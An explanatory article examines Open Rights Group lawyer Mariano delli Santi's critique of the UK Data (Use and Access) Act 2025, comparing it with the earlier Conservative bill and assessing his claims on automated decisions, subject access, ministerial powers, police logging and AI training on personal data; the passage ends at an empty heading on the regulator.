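# Mariano delli Santi and Open Rights Group on the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill and Act

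## What Labour's Data Bill kept and dropped from the Conservative bill

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, or DUA Act, is a United Kingdom law that changes how companies, public bodies and the police may use information about people. The Labour government introduced it as a bill in October 2024, and it became law on 19 June 2025. Much of its text came from a bill that the previous, Conservative government had failed to pass. Mariano delli Santi, Legal and Policy Officer at Open Rights Group (ORG), was among the Act's critics. ORG, founded in 2005, campaigns on privacy and free speech online.

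Delli Santi supports ORG's court cases and lobbying. He concentrates on data protection, artificial intelligence and the growing differences between EU and UK rules, according to his Open Rights Group staff profile, *Mariano delli Santi*. He is a lawyer by training, and Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Mariano delli Santi* lists his degrees from Milan and Tartu. He has also been data protection officer for the political party Volt Europa and a member of a group advising the government on privacy in its One Login identity service.

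### The law that the Bill amended

The UK GDPR, which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit, is the country's main data protection law. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. These include consent and "legitimate interests", which requires the organisation to weigh its own interest against the rights and interests of the person concerned. An organisation that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The law gives extra protection to sensitive "special category data", such as data on health, ethnicity or political opinions. People can make a subject access request to get a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. Article 22 restricted automated decisions that had serious effects and no meaningful human involvement.

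The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced these rules until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission, a body led by a board, succeeded it.

Ministers can change the detail of many British laws by statutory instrument, a legal order that Parliament can approve or reject but not normally amend. Some Acts also let ministers use these orders to change an Act itself.

In June 2021, the European Commission adopted adequacy decisions for the UK, finding that the country protects personal data well enough for it to be sent there from the EU without further safeguards. A serious weakening of British data protection law could put those decisions at risk.

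### Two governments, one line of bills

The Conservative government presented its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) on 18 July 2022. In *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, Open Rights Group examined its 113 clauses and found none that would raise standards of protection. That autumn the minister in charge promised a "truly bespoke, British system" instead, and a second version of the bill was before MPs by the spring of 2023. The House of Lords held its first full debate on the bill on 19 December 2023, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The Prime Minister then called a general election for 4 July 2024, and the bill was not among those that Parliament hurried through in its last days. Llewellyn and Hewson recall in *The Data Use and Access Bill (Part 3)* that this was a relief to data protection specialists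 who feared a rushed passage.

Labour announced a successor to the Conservative bill within weeks of taking office. Computer Weekly's *Here comes the government’s Data Bill* gives its first name as the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill. The government introduced it in the Lords on 23 October 2024 as the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Peers held their second reading debate on 19 November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), and began the report stage on 21 January 2025. A long dispute between the two Houses over copyright and AI training then delayed the Bill's passage. The Lords passed it on 11 June 2025, and it received Royal Assent on 19 June.

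Open Rights Group said in a press release on the day the Bill was published, *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI*, that the text "rehashes many of the provisions" of the Conservative bill. Delli Santi said in the release that the Bill "weakens our rights" and gives organisations more power to use automated decisions, in areas including policing, welfare and immigration. The release did not mention anything that Labour had dropped.

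Delli Santi discussed the deletions about four weeks later in *Data Use and Access Bill*, his briefing for the second reading. He called them "a positive development and a step in the right direction" before turning to what remained. (ORG also published the text on its website without his name.) This is compatible with the reaction in the October release, which did not mention the deletions, since a bill can lose its worst parts and still repeat much of the rest.

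### What Labour dropped

Delli Santi welcomed seven deletions from the earlier bill. The clause numbers below come from the UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, in the version the Conservative government reintroduced for the Commons report stage.

| Dropped proposal | What it would have done | DPDI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of personal data | Protected information only if its holder, or someone likely to receive it, could identify the person by reasonable means | Clause 1 |
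| Wider "democratic engagement" uses | Given elected representatives more freedom to use personal data, including political opinions, to reach constituents and supporters | Clauses 87–88, Schedule 1 |
| "Vexatious or excessive" threshold | Replaced "manifestly unfounded or excessive" as the test for refusing a person's request or charging for it | Clause 8 |
| Cuts to accountability duties | Swapped data protection officers for senior managers, cut record-keeping, loosened risk assessments and freed foreign firms from naming a UK representative | Clauses 14–16, 18–19 |
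| Ministers' strategic priorities | Let the Secretary of State set priorities to which the regulator must have regard | Clause 30 |
| Complaint to the organisation first | Let the regulator turn away people who had not first tried to settle the matter with the organisation | Clause 42 |
| Abolition of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Ended separate oversight of police biometrics and surveillance cameras | Clauses 111–113 |

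Delli Santi's list is accurate. Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two bills, confirms the first five items, although the firm was unsure whether the new definition of personal data would have narrowed the law or merely clarified it. The comparison does not list the other two as removed, but the contents pages of the two bills confirm that they were.

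Two of Labour's deletions were partial. People may still complain directly to the regulator, but Labour kept the related duty on organisations to run their own complaints procedure and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Clifford Chance read that as shifting first-instance complaint handling from the regulator to the organisations. Labour also kept a small rule for politicians in clause 73, which extends a time limit from four days to 30 in the provisions that let elected representatives handle sensitive data when they respond to requests.

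Labour also dropped Conservative proposals that delli Santi did not credit it with dropping. One would have let the Department for Work and Pensions obtain information on benefit claimants' bank accounts. Clifford Chance expected it to return in a separate fraud bill, and in his briefing, delli Santi mentions only the coming new powers. Another would have let charities, political parties and other non-commercial bodies send marketing messages without prior consent to people who had already dealt with them. Llewellyn and Hewson note that the part covering charities came back in January 2025, while the Bill was in the Lords.

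In written evidence to MPs in May 2023, Open Rights Group (ORG) asked Parliament to scrap the Conservative bill's lower threshold for refusing requests, its cuts to accountability duties, its looser rules on sending data abroad, its threats to the regulator's independence and its powers for ministers to override Acts. Labour's bill dropped the lower threshold and the cuts to accountability duties, and partly met ORG's demand on the regulator. It kept the rules on sending data abroad and the ministerial powers.

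### What Labour kept

Delli Santi asked the Lords to remove or change ten clauses and four schedules. He listed most of them under headings with the word "still" in brackets, to show that they were carried over from the Conservative bill. The middle column describes each as it stood in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the October 2024 text.

| DUA Bill | What it does | DPDI Bill |
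|---|---|---|
| Clause 70 | Creates "recognised legitimate interests", purposes that need no weighing against the person's interests, and lets ministers add more | Clause 5 |
| Clause 71 | Rewrites the test for reusing data and lets ministers add "compatible purposes" that pass it automatically | Clause 6 |
| Clause 74 | Lets ministers bring further kinds of data use under the special category rules | None |
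| Clause 77 | Excuses researchers, archivists and statisticians from telling people about a new use of their data if that would take disproportionate effort | Clause 10 |
| Clause 78 | Limits the answer to a subject access request to what a "reasonable and proportionate search" can find | Later text only |
| Clause 80 | Replaces Article 22 and allows most solely automated decisions, with safeguards | Clause 12 |
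| Clause 81 | Ends the duty of the police to log why they consulted or disclosed personal data | Clause 17 |
| Clause 85 | Restates the safeguards for research and lets ministers add detail | Clause 24 |
| Clause 90 | Gives the regulator a principal objective and a list of matters to consider, such as innovation and competition | Clause 29 |
| Clause 91 | Lets ministers require codes of practice and obliges the regulator to consult them on the drafting | Clause 31 |
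| Schedule 4 | Lists the first recognised legitimate interests, among them national security, crime and safeguarding | Schedule 1 |
| Schedule 5 | Lists the first compatible purposes, among them crime, emergencies and tax collection | Schedule 2 |
| Schedule 7 | Sets a new test for sending data abroad | Schedule 5 |
| Schedule 14 | Sets out the make-up of the Information Commission, including its non-executive members | Schedule 13 |

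Most of the list accurately records what Labour inherited. Clifford Chance found "much of the DUA Bill" substantially similar to the Conservatives' DPDI Bill, more so than many commentators had expected, and Wilkins (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*, called it essentially a revised version of that bill. Clause 78 is not in the print of the DPDI Bill used here, but both law-firm comparisons, which used the later text, trace it to that bill.

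Clause 74 is the exception. Clifford Chance lists it among Labour's additions, so delli Santi's "still" is wrong there. He also described the clause too broadly, as a power to add or remove categories of sensitive data. Ministers may add categories and later remove those they added, but they cannot use the clause to remove protection from health, ethnicity or anything else already on the statutory list.

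Delli Santi overstated three other provisions. He wrote that clauses 77 and 78 together cut back transparency wherever informing people would take disproportionate effort. Clause 77's new exemption for data that an organisation collects directly from a person covers only research, archiving and statistics. For data from other sources, the law already had an exemption for disproportionate effort, which clause 77 rewords. He also wrote that ministers could "add or remove safeguards" on research and on automated decisions. Clauses 85 and 80 respectively bar ministers from amending the core safeguards in these fields. However, clause 80 lets them declare that the safeguards don't apply to a type of decision because it involves enough human input or has too slight an effect.

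Delli Santi's last overstatement concerns clause 91, which he said would give ministers a power to advise for or against a code before the regulator could put it to Parliament. The clause contains no such power. His description is closer to clause 33 of the Conservative bill, on ministerial approval of codes, which has no counterpart in Labour's bill and which he could have listed among the deletions. His executive summary is more accurate, since it mentions only a requirement to consult the minister.

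Labour also narrowed one power it inherited. The Conservative bill let a minister add a recognised legitimate interest if they considered it "appropriate", after having regard to people's rights and the needs of children. Clause 70 of Labour's bill also requires the minister to consider the use of data necessary to safeguard one of the public interests listed in Article 23 of the UK GDPR. The minister still makes this judgment, so the change does not fully answer the objection to such powers, but the briefing does not mention the change.

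Labour also kept provisions that are not on his list: the looser rules on cookies, the wide definition of scientific research, the extra time for organisations that need more information before they answer a request, and new exemptions for national security. ORG had criticised the changes on research and time limits in its October release, but the November briefing makes no recommendation on either.

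### The government's case and the lawyers' view

The government presented the Bill as a measure for growth and better public services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the data protection changes as "targeted reforms" that keep standards high while resolving a lack of clarity that holds back the safe use of some new technologies. According to the notes, the regulator would gain stronger powers and keep its full independence. Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* reports that Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who presented the Bill to the Lords, told peers the government had revisited earlier measures "watering down the accountability framework". Clifford Chance thought most of the deletions served to protect the UK's adequacy status.

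Ministers forecast that the Bill would generate £10 billion over ten years. In October, delli Santi responded by asking "at what cost to the privacy, security and dignity" of the public the billions would come. The forecast covers the whole Bill, and a large part of the Bill has little to do with his complaints. That part includes schemes for customers to move their data between suppliers, a register of digital identity services, a map of underground pipes and cables, and electronic records of births and deaths. The forecast therefore doesn't show how much the contested clauses are worth by themselves.

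The Information Commissioner, whose office the Bill would replace, called it a "positive package of reforms" but asked for more clarity on some points, according to Ashfords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). Lawyers who advise companies mostly found it mild. When the Bill became law, DLA Piper wrote of "very limited changes" that would hardly alter daily compliance for most businesses. Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at Hogan Lovells, told Linkomies that even the word "reform" was probably overkill (*Data (Use and Access) Bill 2025 becomes law*, 2025).

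This contradicts delli Santi less than it seems to. DLA Piper was estimating how much work the Act would create for organisations, and lifting a prohibition creates very little, whereas delli Santi was asking what people lose when the prohibition goes. Two commercial lawyers, Llewellyn and Hewson of Stephenson Harwood, partly agreed with him. They called the change on automated decisions "significant" and accepted that it "may ultimately reduce protections for individuals".

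## The case against the clauses on automated decisions and access to data

Clause 80 of the Bill, now section 80 of the Act, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the change that Llewellyn and Hewson called significant. Delli Santi opened his briefing to the Lords with this change, then turned to clauses 77 and 78, which concern what organisations must tell people about their data.

### The old Article 22

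Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling (the use of data to assess or predict something about a person). The right applied only to decisions that had a legal effect on the person or affected them in a similarly significant way. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the text. The standard example is an online lender's automatic refusal of credit.

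An organisation could still take such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it, or if the person had explicitly consented. An organisation that relied on contract or consent had to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions based on domestic law, the safeguards came from that law and from section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

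Even when an exception applied, the software could use special category data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and again with safeguards.

### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces the old article on automated decisions with four new ones. Under the definitions in Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The Act keeps the test of legal or similarly significant effects.

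Article 22B keeps part of the restriction, covering significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data. An organisation may fully automate these decisions if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data behind them. Otherwise it must show a substantial public interest, and also that the decision is necessary for a contract or that a law requires or authorises it. Article 22B also forbids solely automated decisions that rely on a recognised legitimate interest. An organisation may fully automate any other significant decision if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data.

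Article 22C lists the safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone using personal data. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which both Houses must approve. The regulations can declare that a type of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement, or that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. A declaration can bring a whole class of decisions under Articles 22B and 22C or remove it from them. The regulations can also add to the safeguards, but they cannot amend Article 22C. Delli Santi wrote that a minister could designate systems as exempt from the safeguards. Article 22D isn't worded that way, but a declaration removing a class of decisions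 could have the same effect.

A parallel set of rules allows the police to withhold the safeguards, including the information, for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, a human must meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, though the police need not tell the person about it.

### A refused loan under both regimes

Suppose a lender's software rejects a loan application because of the applicant's income and repayment history, and no employee looks at the case. Under Article 22, the lender needed an exception to do this. It would probably have argued that the automated check was necessary for entering into a loan contract, or asked for explicit consent on the application form. If neither exception applied, an employee had to make the decision. Otherwise, the applicant could ask for a human to review it.

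Under the new articles, the lender can let software make the decision without relying on an exception, provided it has a legal ground for using the data, such as legitimate interests, and provides the Article 22C safeguards. The applicant can still ask for a human to intervene, but can no longer object that software alone made the decision.

Suppose the software also uses a record of the applicant's illness. The old law required one of the exceptions plus either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and the new law requires nearly the same. A commercial lender would struggle to show a substantial public interest, so it would normally need consent. Article 22B, read literally, requires the consent to cover the income data too, which is slightly stricter than the old law.

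The outcome therefore depends heavily on which data counts as sensitive. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who tabled many of the amendments to clause 80, raised this at report stage, as recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Postcode, nationality and sex are outside the special categories of sensitive data, so software may now refuse a loan on those grounds without meeting the conditions in Article 22B. The Equality Act still applies to the lender, but the applicant would have to suspect discrimination before invoking it.

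### Who carries the burden

Delli Santi argued that clause 80 would take the right away "in most circumstances" and require people to "scrutinise, contest and assert their rights" against systems beyond their control. For ordinary data, the loan example supports his argument. The lender used to have to justify the automation, but now the applicant has to doubt the result and challenge it. An applicant whose lender already had a good contract argument has lost little, so the overall loss depends on how often organisations already relied on contract or consent. Delli Santi gives no figures for that.

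He also answered three arguments that, by his account, the government made at a ministerial roundtable that ORG attended.

One argument for lifting the restriction was that it would help AI spread through society. Delli Santi replied that it would favour unsafe systems, whose unfair decisions would eventually destroy public trust and so hold AI back. The government's public argument, in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was that organisations did not know when Article 22 let them automate decisions, and that some made "hollow attempts at token human involvement" to escape it. Both sides made predictions without supplying measurements. The complaint about token involvement suggests that Article 22 was constraining organisations, since they would otherwise have had no reason to evade it.

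The government also said that clause 80 made the safeguards clearer. Delli Santi called this incorrect, saying that Articles 22A to 22C "do not provide any additional safeguard or clarity". He is wrong about the safeguards, though the gains are small. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about the decision, which was not on Article 22's own list of safeguards. This adds only a little, because other parts of the UK GDPR already required organisations to tell people about automated decisions and the logic involved. The legislation itself now requires human involvement to be meaningful, and consent to the use of sensitive data has to cover more than before. The ban on relying on a recognised legitimate interest adds nothing to the old protection, because the same Act created that ground.

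Delli Santi has a better case on clarity. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and it requires that people be given information about a decision without specifying that this must include reasons. Lord Lucas, a Conservative, told the Lords that he had studied clause 80 for the safeguards the minister described and had failed to find them. He wanted automated systems to provide explanations for their decisions, and spoke of young job applicants who receive hundreds of unexplained rejections. Those rejections came while Article 22 was still in force, which counts against delli Santi's description of it as "highly effective".

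The last argument was that people could still opt out through Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the right to object to the use of one's data. Delli Santi correctly replied that an organisation can override an objection, but he went too far in adding that the person must prove that their objection prevails. The person has to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the organisation must then demonstrate compelling reasons to continue. He also contrasted Article 21 with an "unconditional" right under Article 22, although he had set out the exceptions to that right two pages earlier. He left out the stronger point that Article 21 covers data used for legitimate interests or public tasks, so a lender that relies on a contract need not consider an objection.

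### The cases he relied on

Delli Santi cited Amsterdam rulings against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as proof that Article 22 had protected workers from unfair dismissals and wage deductions. Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, described the Uber case to the Lords committee on 16 December 2024 (Hansard, *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024*, 2024). Uber's system had flagged drivers for fraud, and the company dismissed them without appeal. The court found that human involvement was little more than "a purely symbolic act", and that Uber had not made clear what the people involved knew or were qualified to do.

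The drivers would probably win that point under Article 22A as well, because symbolic human involvement is not meaningful. They would lose the argument that Uber should not have automated dismissals in the first place. Colville feared that a minister could use Article 22D to declare that involvement of the kind Uber offered was enough, and that British drivers would then lose the safeguards too.

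In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. Article 22 therefore applied to the agency as well as the lender. Delli Santi wrote that Article 22 had protected people from being "unfairly disadvantaged" by credit scores, but the court answered a question of law and did not rule on whether any score was unfair. Like the Amsterdam rulings, the judgment applies the EU's version of Article 22 and does not bind British courts. Delli Santi's briefing cites no British case in which the article protected anyone.

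His British example is an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions that, he wrote, "falsely flagged" 200,000 people for fraudulent activity. The Guardian headline in his footnote uses the milder phrase "possible fraud and error". The flags led to checks by officials and did not by themselves decide anyone's benefit. Article 22 was in force when the errors occurred, but it covered only solely automated decisions, so it would not normally have applied. Colville gave a similar example, a model that the department uses to screen requests for advances on universal credit. The department's own analysis found that, for every protected characteristic it examined, some groups were more likely than others to be wrongly referred. Cases like these do little to support keeping Article 22 as it was, but they are good evidence for extending it.

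### Partly automated decisions in the Lords

Delli Santi asked Parliament to drop clause 80 and extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, which the ICO had recommended in 2021 in response to a government consultation. Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd supported a milder extension in committee, to "predominantly" automated decisions. Parts of Clement-Jones's speech follow delli Santi's briefing almost word for word, and he read out a letter to the Secretary of State that ORG had co-ordinated.

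Kidron argued that organisations could otherwise escape their duties by adding a trivial human step. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, replied that a predominantly automated decision already includes meaningful human involvement, so it needs no extra safeguards. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, agreed with her that a sliding scale would make a clear rule less clear.

Jones's reply addresses the trivial human step, which Article 22A already covers, but not the official who has real authority yet mostly follows the software. That official's involvement may well count as meaningful, in which case the people affected get none of the Article 22C safeguards.

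The line between the two cases depends on what "meaningful" means, and Jones had difficulty with this. Clement-Jones proposed an amendment requiring the human reviewer to have the competence, training and authority to change the decision. Jones had tabled the same amendment to the DPDI Bill while in opposition, but now thought ICO guidance would be enough. She told peers that the Secretary of State "does not define meaningful human involvement" and that it was best judged case by case, although Article 22D lets the Secretary of State define it for whole classes of cases. Clement-Jones called this "slightly splitting hairs". Lord Knight, from Jones's own party, asked how an organisation could know in advance that its judgment was right. These exchanges weaken the government's claim to have made the law clearer.

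Camrose and Colville also tried to remove the powers in Article 22D. Jones replied that ministers needed them to keep protections up to date as technology changed. Clement-Jones withdrew his lead amendment, peers did not press the others, and the committee agreed clause 80 unchanged.

He returned at report stage on 21 January 2025 with amendments to delete the clause, cover predominantly automated decisions, and require a definition of meaningful human involvement, or an explanation for its absence, within six months. By then the government had promised an ICO code of practice on automated decisions. The Lords voted on a different proposal, Camrose's amendment to write five AI principles into clause 80, and rejected it by 112 votes to 79, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Section 80 as enacted still covers only decisions that are solely automated and does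 not define "meaningful".

In *The Data Use and Access Bill*, his briefing to MPs the next month, delli Santi (2025) repeated his section on automated decisions almost unchanged. He did not answer Jones's reply about predominantly automated decisions, even though it directly addressed his main proposal.

Section 80 took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, notes that it does not apply retroactively and describes the change as one from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Ministers had left the new test largely to guidance, but the ICO did not open a consultation on its updated guidance until 31 March 2026, nearly eight weeks after organisations became subject to the test.

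An analysis by the commercial law firm Hogan Lovells supports delli Santi's view of the scale of the change. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes section 80, together with the looser rules on reusing data to train AI, as the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

### "Reasonable and proportionate" searches

Delli Santi thought that clause 78, which limits the response to a subject access request to a "reasonable and proportionate search", would reward organisations for keeping disorganised records, because the harder their records were to search, the less they would have to do to answer a request. He also argued that AI developers could ignore requests for personal data if they built systems from which it was hard to retrieve.

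Jones told the Lords that the clause would not change what organisations had to do, because it reflected existing case law, ICO guidance and the EU principle of proportionality. She named no cases, but *Ittihadieh v 5–11 Cheyne Gardens* (2017) is a clear example. The Court of Appeal held there that the previous data protection law required only a reasonable and proportionate search. The clause took effect on 19 June 2025 and is backdated to 1 January 2024, according to Mondaq's *What you need to know about the Data Use and Access Act*. The earlier date fits her explanation, since general principles of EU law such as proportionality dropped out of UK law at the end of 2023.

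Delli Santi overstated the old right of access when he called it "an unconditional right" that did not allow organisations to refuse or to answer only in part. Organisations could already refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, and he had welcomed the decision to keep that threshold. The Data Protection Act 2018 contains further exemptions, including one on immigration that ORG had challenged in court.

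The incentive he described is real, but it existed before clause 78. He also overstated its strength when he wrote that an organisation's capacity to comply "defines the extent of their obligation". The regulator and the courts judge what is reasonable, and they need not accept bad filing as an excuse. A better complaint would have been that Parliament wrote the limit into legislation without excluding difficulties that an organisation creates for itself. Clement-Jones came close to this with an amendment to require guidance within six months on what the words mean, but he did not press it.

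Delli Santi gave no source for his claim that the opacity of AI systems is "not due to technical limitations" but to developers' choices. When Clement-Jones used the passage in the Lords, he softened "not" to "not principally". Choices about record-keeping do matter, since a developer can keep a searchable copy of its training data, but finding one person's details inside a trained model is a hard technical problem.

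### Telling people about new uses of their data

In December 2024 the Lords debated clause 77 as an exemption for research, whereas delli Santi had described it as a general cut in transparency. Colville was concerned that AI companies would describe model training as scientific research and then argue that they could not contact millions of people. He had some basis for this, since commercial work can qualify as scientific research, according to the Explanatory Notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

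Jones answered that the new exemption applies only to data an organisation has collected directly from the person, so a company that scrapes the web cannot use it. She said an organisation also could not invoke the older exemption, for data from other sources, merely because of the number of people involved. Her answer does not cover companies that train models on their own users' data, but a company that holds its users' email addresses would find it hard to argue that writing to them is disproportionate.

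The government also resisted pressure to loosen these rules further. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted to let marketing companies combine the open electoral register with other data without notifying everyone on the register. Jones refused in committee, saying that transparency is a key principle of data protection, and Harding brought the proposal back in January, as Hansard's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025) records.

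In February 2025, two months after the committee debate, delli Santi gave MPs the same broad description of clause 77 that he had given the Lords. He again asked for the clause to be removed and did not mention research or Colville's narrower amendments.

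## Amendments sought on ministers' powers, policing, AI training and the regulator

Lord Clement-Jones had tabled amendments against most of the clauses that ORG opposed, including the one on automated decisions. In December, while the Lords committee was sitting, delli Santi (2024) explained in *DUA Bill* why ORG supported them. Peers accepted none of them. The following February, delli Santi (2025) used *DUA Bill*, his written evidence to the Commons committee, to ask MPs to table the amendments again and to add a proposal of his own on AI training.

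### Ministers' powers

Clause 70 lets the Secretary of State add recognised legitimate interests by statutory instrument, and clause 71 does the same for compatible purposes. Clement-Jones wanted to remove both powers, so that any addition would need a new Act. Delli Santi supported him mainly because Parliament almost never refuses an instrument. He quoted a finding by the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, that the Commons had rejected none since 1979. These clauses use instruments that need Parliament's active approval, and Big Brother Watch (2025), another campaign group, said the Commons last defeated one of that kind in 1978. Part of that record may reflect ministers holding back instruments they expected to lose, but a government with a majority can usually get an instrument through.

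Delli Santi also complained that the new minister had "opted not to express their views" on why the powers were necessary. This was out of date by February, because Baroness Jones had defended the powers on 10 December, as Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 10th Dec 2024* (2024) records. She said ministers needed to keep the list of interests up to date and would probably use the power sparingly. They would have to consult the ICO, and Labour had already tied any addition to the public interests in Article 23. On clause 71, she said ministers already had a similar power under the Data Protection Act 2018.

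Jones's case was weakest on why ministers needed the clause 70 power. In March 2024, when she was in opposition, she had told the Conservative minister that "there is no strong reason for needing that extra power", and Clement-Jones quoted this back to her. He also pointed out that Article 23 includes a catch-all for other important objectives of general public interest. He suggested that a future minister might use it to add workplace productivity to the list, and employers could then monitor their staff without weighing the effect on them. Baroness Kidron asked why better ICO guidance on the weighing exercise would not be enough. Jones answered that organisations wanted more confidence about when they could use data, but this did not explain why ministers should be able to add to the list.

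The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks bills for excessive ministerial powers, had reported on 28 November. Clement-Jones told peers that the committee had heavily criticised the clause 70 power, and he accused the government of ignoring the committee as the Conservatives had. Jones promised a response within the usual time. Viscount Camrose, whose party had proposed the same powers, was content with them. With both front benches against him, Clement-Jones withdrew his lead amendment, and both powers are in the Act.

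Delli Santi also warned in his February evidence that a governing party could change the rules on voters' data a few months before polling day, and that opposition parties might worry that Labour would use the powers to obtain more commercial data. This is plausible, since the DPDI Bill had made democratic engagement a recognised legitimate interest. However, listing a new interest only removes the need to weigh it against people's own interests, so parties would still have to meet the special category conditions for using data on political opinions.

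He also warned of a British version of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in January 2025. Its staff sought access to large federal databases, and opponents were challenging it in court under American privacy law. Delli Santi argued that a "rogue" British government would only need to lay statutory instruments to make such a seizure of data legal, and that this would make a coup easier.

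This goes too far, because both Houses would have to approve the instruments and Jones had told peers that public bodies could not rely on recognised legitimate interests. Clause 71 is the more likely route, since a new compatible purpose could help one department reuse data that another had collected. But judges can strike down an instrument, unlike an Act. Delli Santi's briefing to MPs asked for the use of these powers to remain open to judicial challenge, which it already was. A more realistic danger is that a majority government passes a modest change after a short debate that few people notice.

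### Policing and requests from public bodies

Suppose a council asks a letting agent for a tenant's records. Previously, an agent who wanted to share them would have relied on legitimate interests, which meant weighing the request against the tenant's own interests. Under Schedule 4, the agent can skip that step if the council states that it needs the data for a public task with a basis in law. Schedule 5 also removes the check on whether the disclosure is compatible with the agent's original reason for collecting the data.

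Clement-Jones opposed both schedules and thought the words on public bodies' requests "probably the most dangerous" in Schedule 4. Big Brother Watch was more worried about the entry on crime. It cited the lawyer Alex Lawrence-Archer's warning that people could rely on that entry to film their neighbours' homes. Jones replied that some data had to move without delay, and that organisations would still have to show that each use was necessary and proportionate. The Lords committee agreed Schedule 4 unchanged, and both schedules became law.

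Delli Santi called the result "quasi-unconditional data sharing", which overstates it because the necessity test and the extra rules for special category data remain. The letting agent can also refuse, since Schedule 4 permits disclosure but does not require it. But an agent who is willing to hand over the records no longer has to consider how that might affect the tenant. In his briefing to MPs, delli Santi said people may avoid digital identity services if they fear their data will end up with the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions.

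The Data Protection Act 2018 required police systems to log who consulted or disclosed a record, when and why, and Clause 81 removed the requirement to log why. Delli Santi objected, citing the case of Sarah Everard, whom a serving Metropolitan Police officer murdered in 2021. The force had admitted investigating more than 100 staff over inappropriate access to information about her, and delli Santi thought this was probably a small part of a larger problem.

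The government argued that an officer misusing a database was unlikely to record an honest reason, and that dropping the requirement to give one would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. The first argument has some force, because investigators find improper searches mainly from the record of who looked and when, which the police must still keep. But having to enter a reason may deter an officer, and investigators can try to disprove a false one. The Everard case doesn't settle the matter, because delli Santi did not say whether recorded reasons had helped to identify the staff involved. Clement-Jones's amendment to keep the requirement failed.

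### Training AI on personal data

Many AI developers train their models on personal data without consent, relying on legitimate interests. Delli Santi argued that a purely commercial interest could not justify such a risky use of data. He proposed a new Article 6(3) of the UK GDPR to stop developers from relying on legitimate interests unless they released the model's components free of charge for anyone to use, study, modify and share. The components included the code, parameters and training data.

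He contrasted the ICO with regulators in the EU, where Meta had suspended its plans to train AI on users' data and X had given a binding undertaking about its model. He rejected the argument that free use of personal data would help the economy. He wrote that, as with copyright, it would enrich large technology companies "without putting a single pound in our pockets".

He said that the proposed text would leave non-commercial AI development free to use legitimate interests, but under its wording this depends on whether a model is open, not on whether it is commercial. A charity that built a private model to detect fraud would lose this legal ground, while a company that published everything could keep it. The text also does not define "Artificial Intelligence models", so the ban might cover spam filters as well as chatbots.

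The condition on training data causes a worse problem, because a developer would have to publish the dataset to qualify, including any personal data in it, and that could harm people more than the training did. Many models that companies call "open" would not qualify, because their developers release the parameters but not the data. For most large models, then, the amendment would have required consent or another legal ground, and a company that scrapes the web has no practical way to ask everyone whose data it collects. Delli Santi may well have wanted that outcome, but he presented the amendment as a clarification of existing law.

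The law supported his position less clearly than this suggests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could be a lawful basis for AI training in some cases. Meta began training on EU users' public posts in May 2025, so his contrast between Britain and the EU soon weakened.

Jones had already given the government's view in the Lords on 16 December, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024). She said that a company that scraped the web would still have to weigh its interests against other people's, and that the ICO expected developers who were not open about their scraping to struggle with that test. When Kidron asked how much enforcement action the ICO had taken against scraping, Jones had no figure and offered to write to her. Kidron's question supports delli Santi's broader complaint,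 since the test protects few people if nobody enforces it.

The Act contains no version of Article 6(3). In a related vote at report stage in January 2025, peers limited the research exception for reusing data to research in the public interest, according to UK Parliament's *Lords tidies up Data Use and Access Bill*. Viscount Colville had sought a public interest test because he was worried about AI companies. The Commons later removed the limit.

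### The regulator's duties and its record

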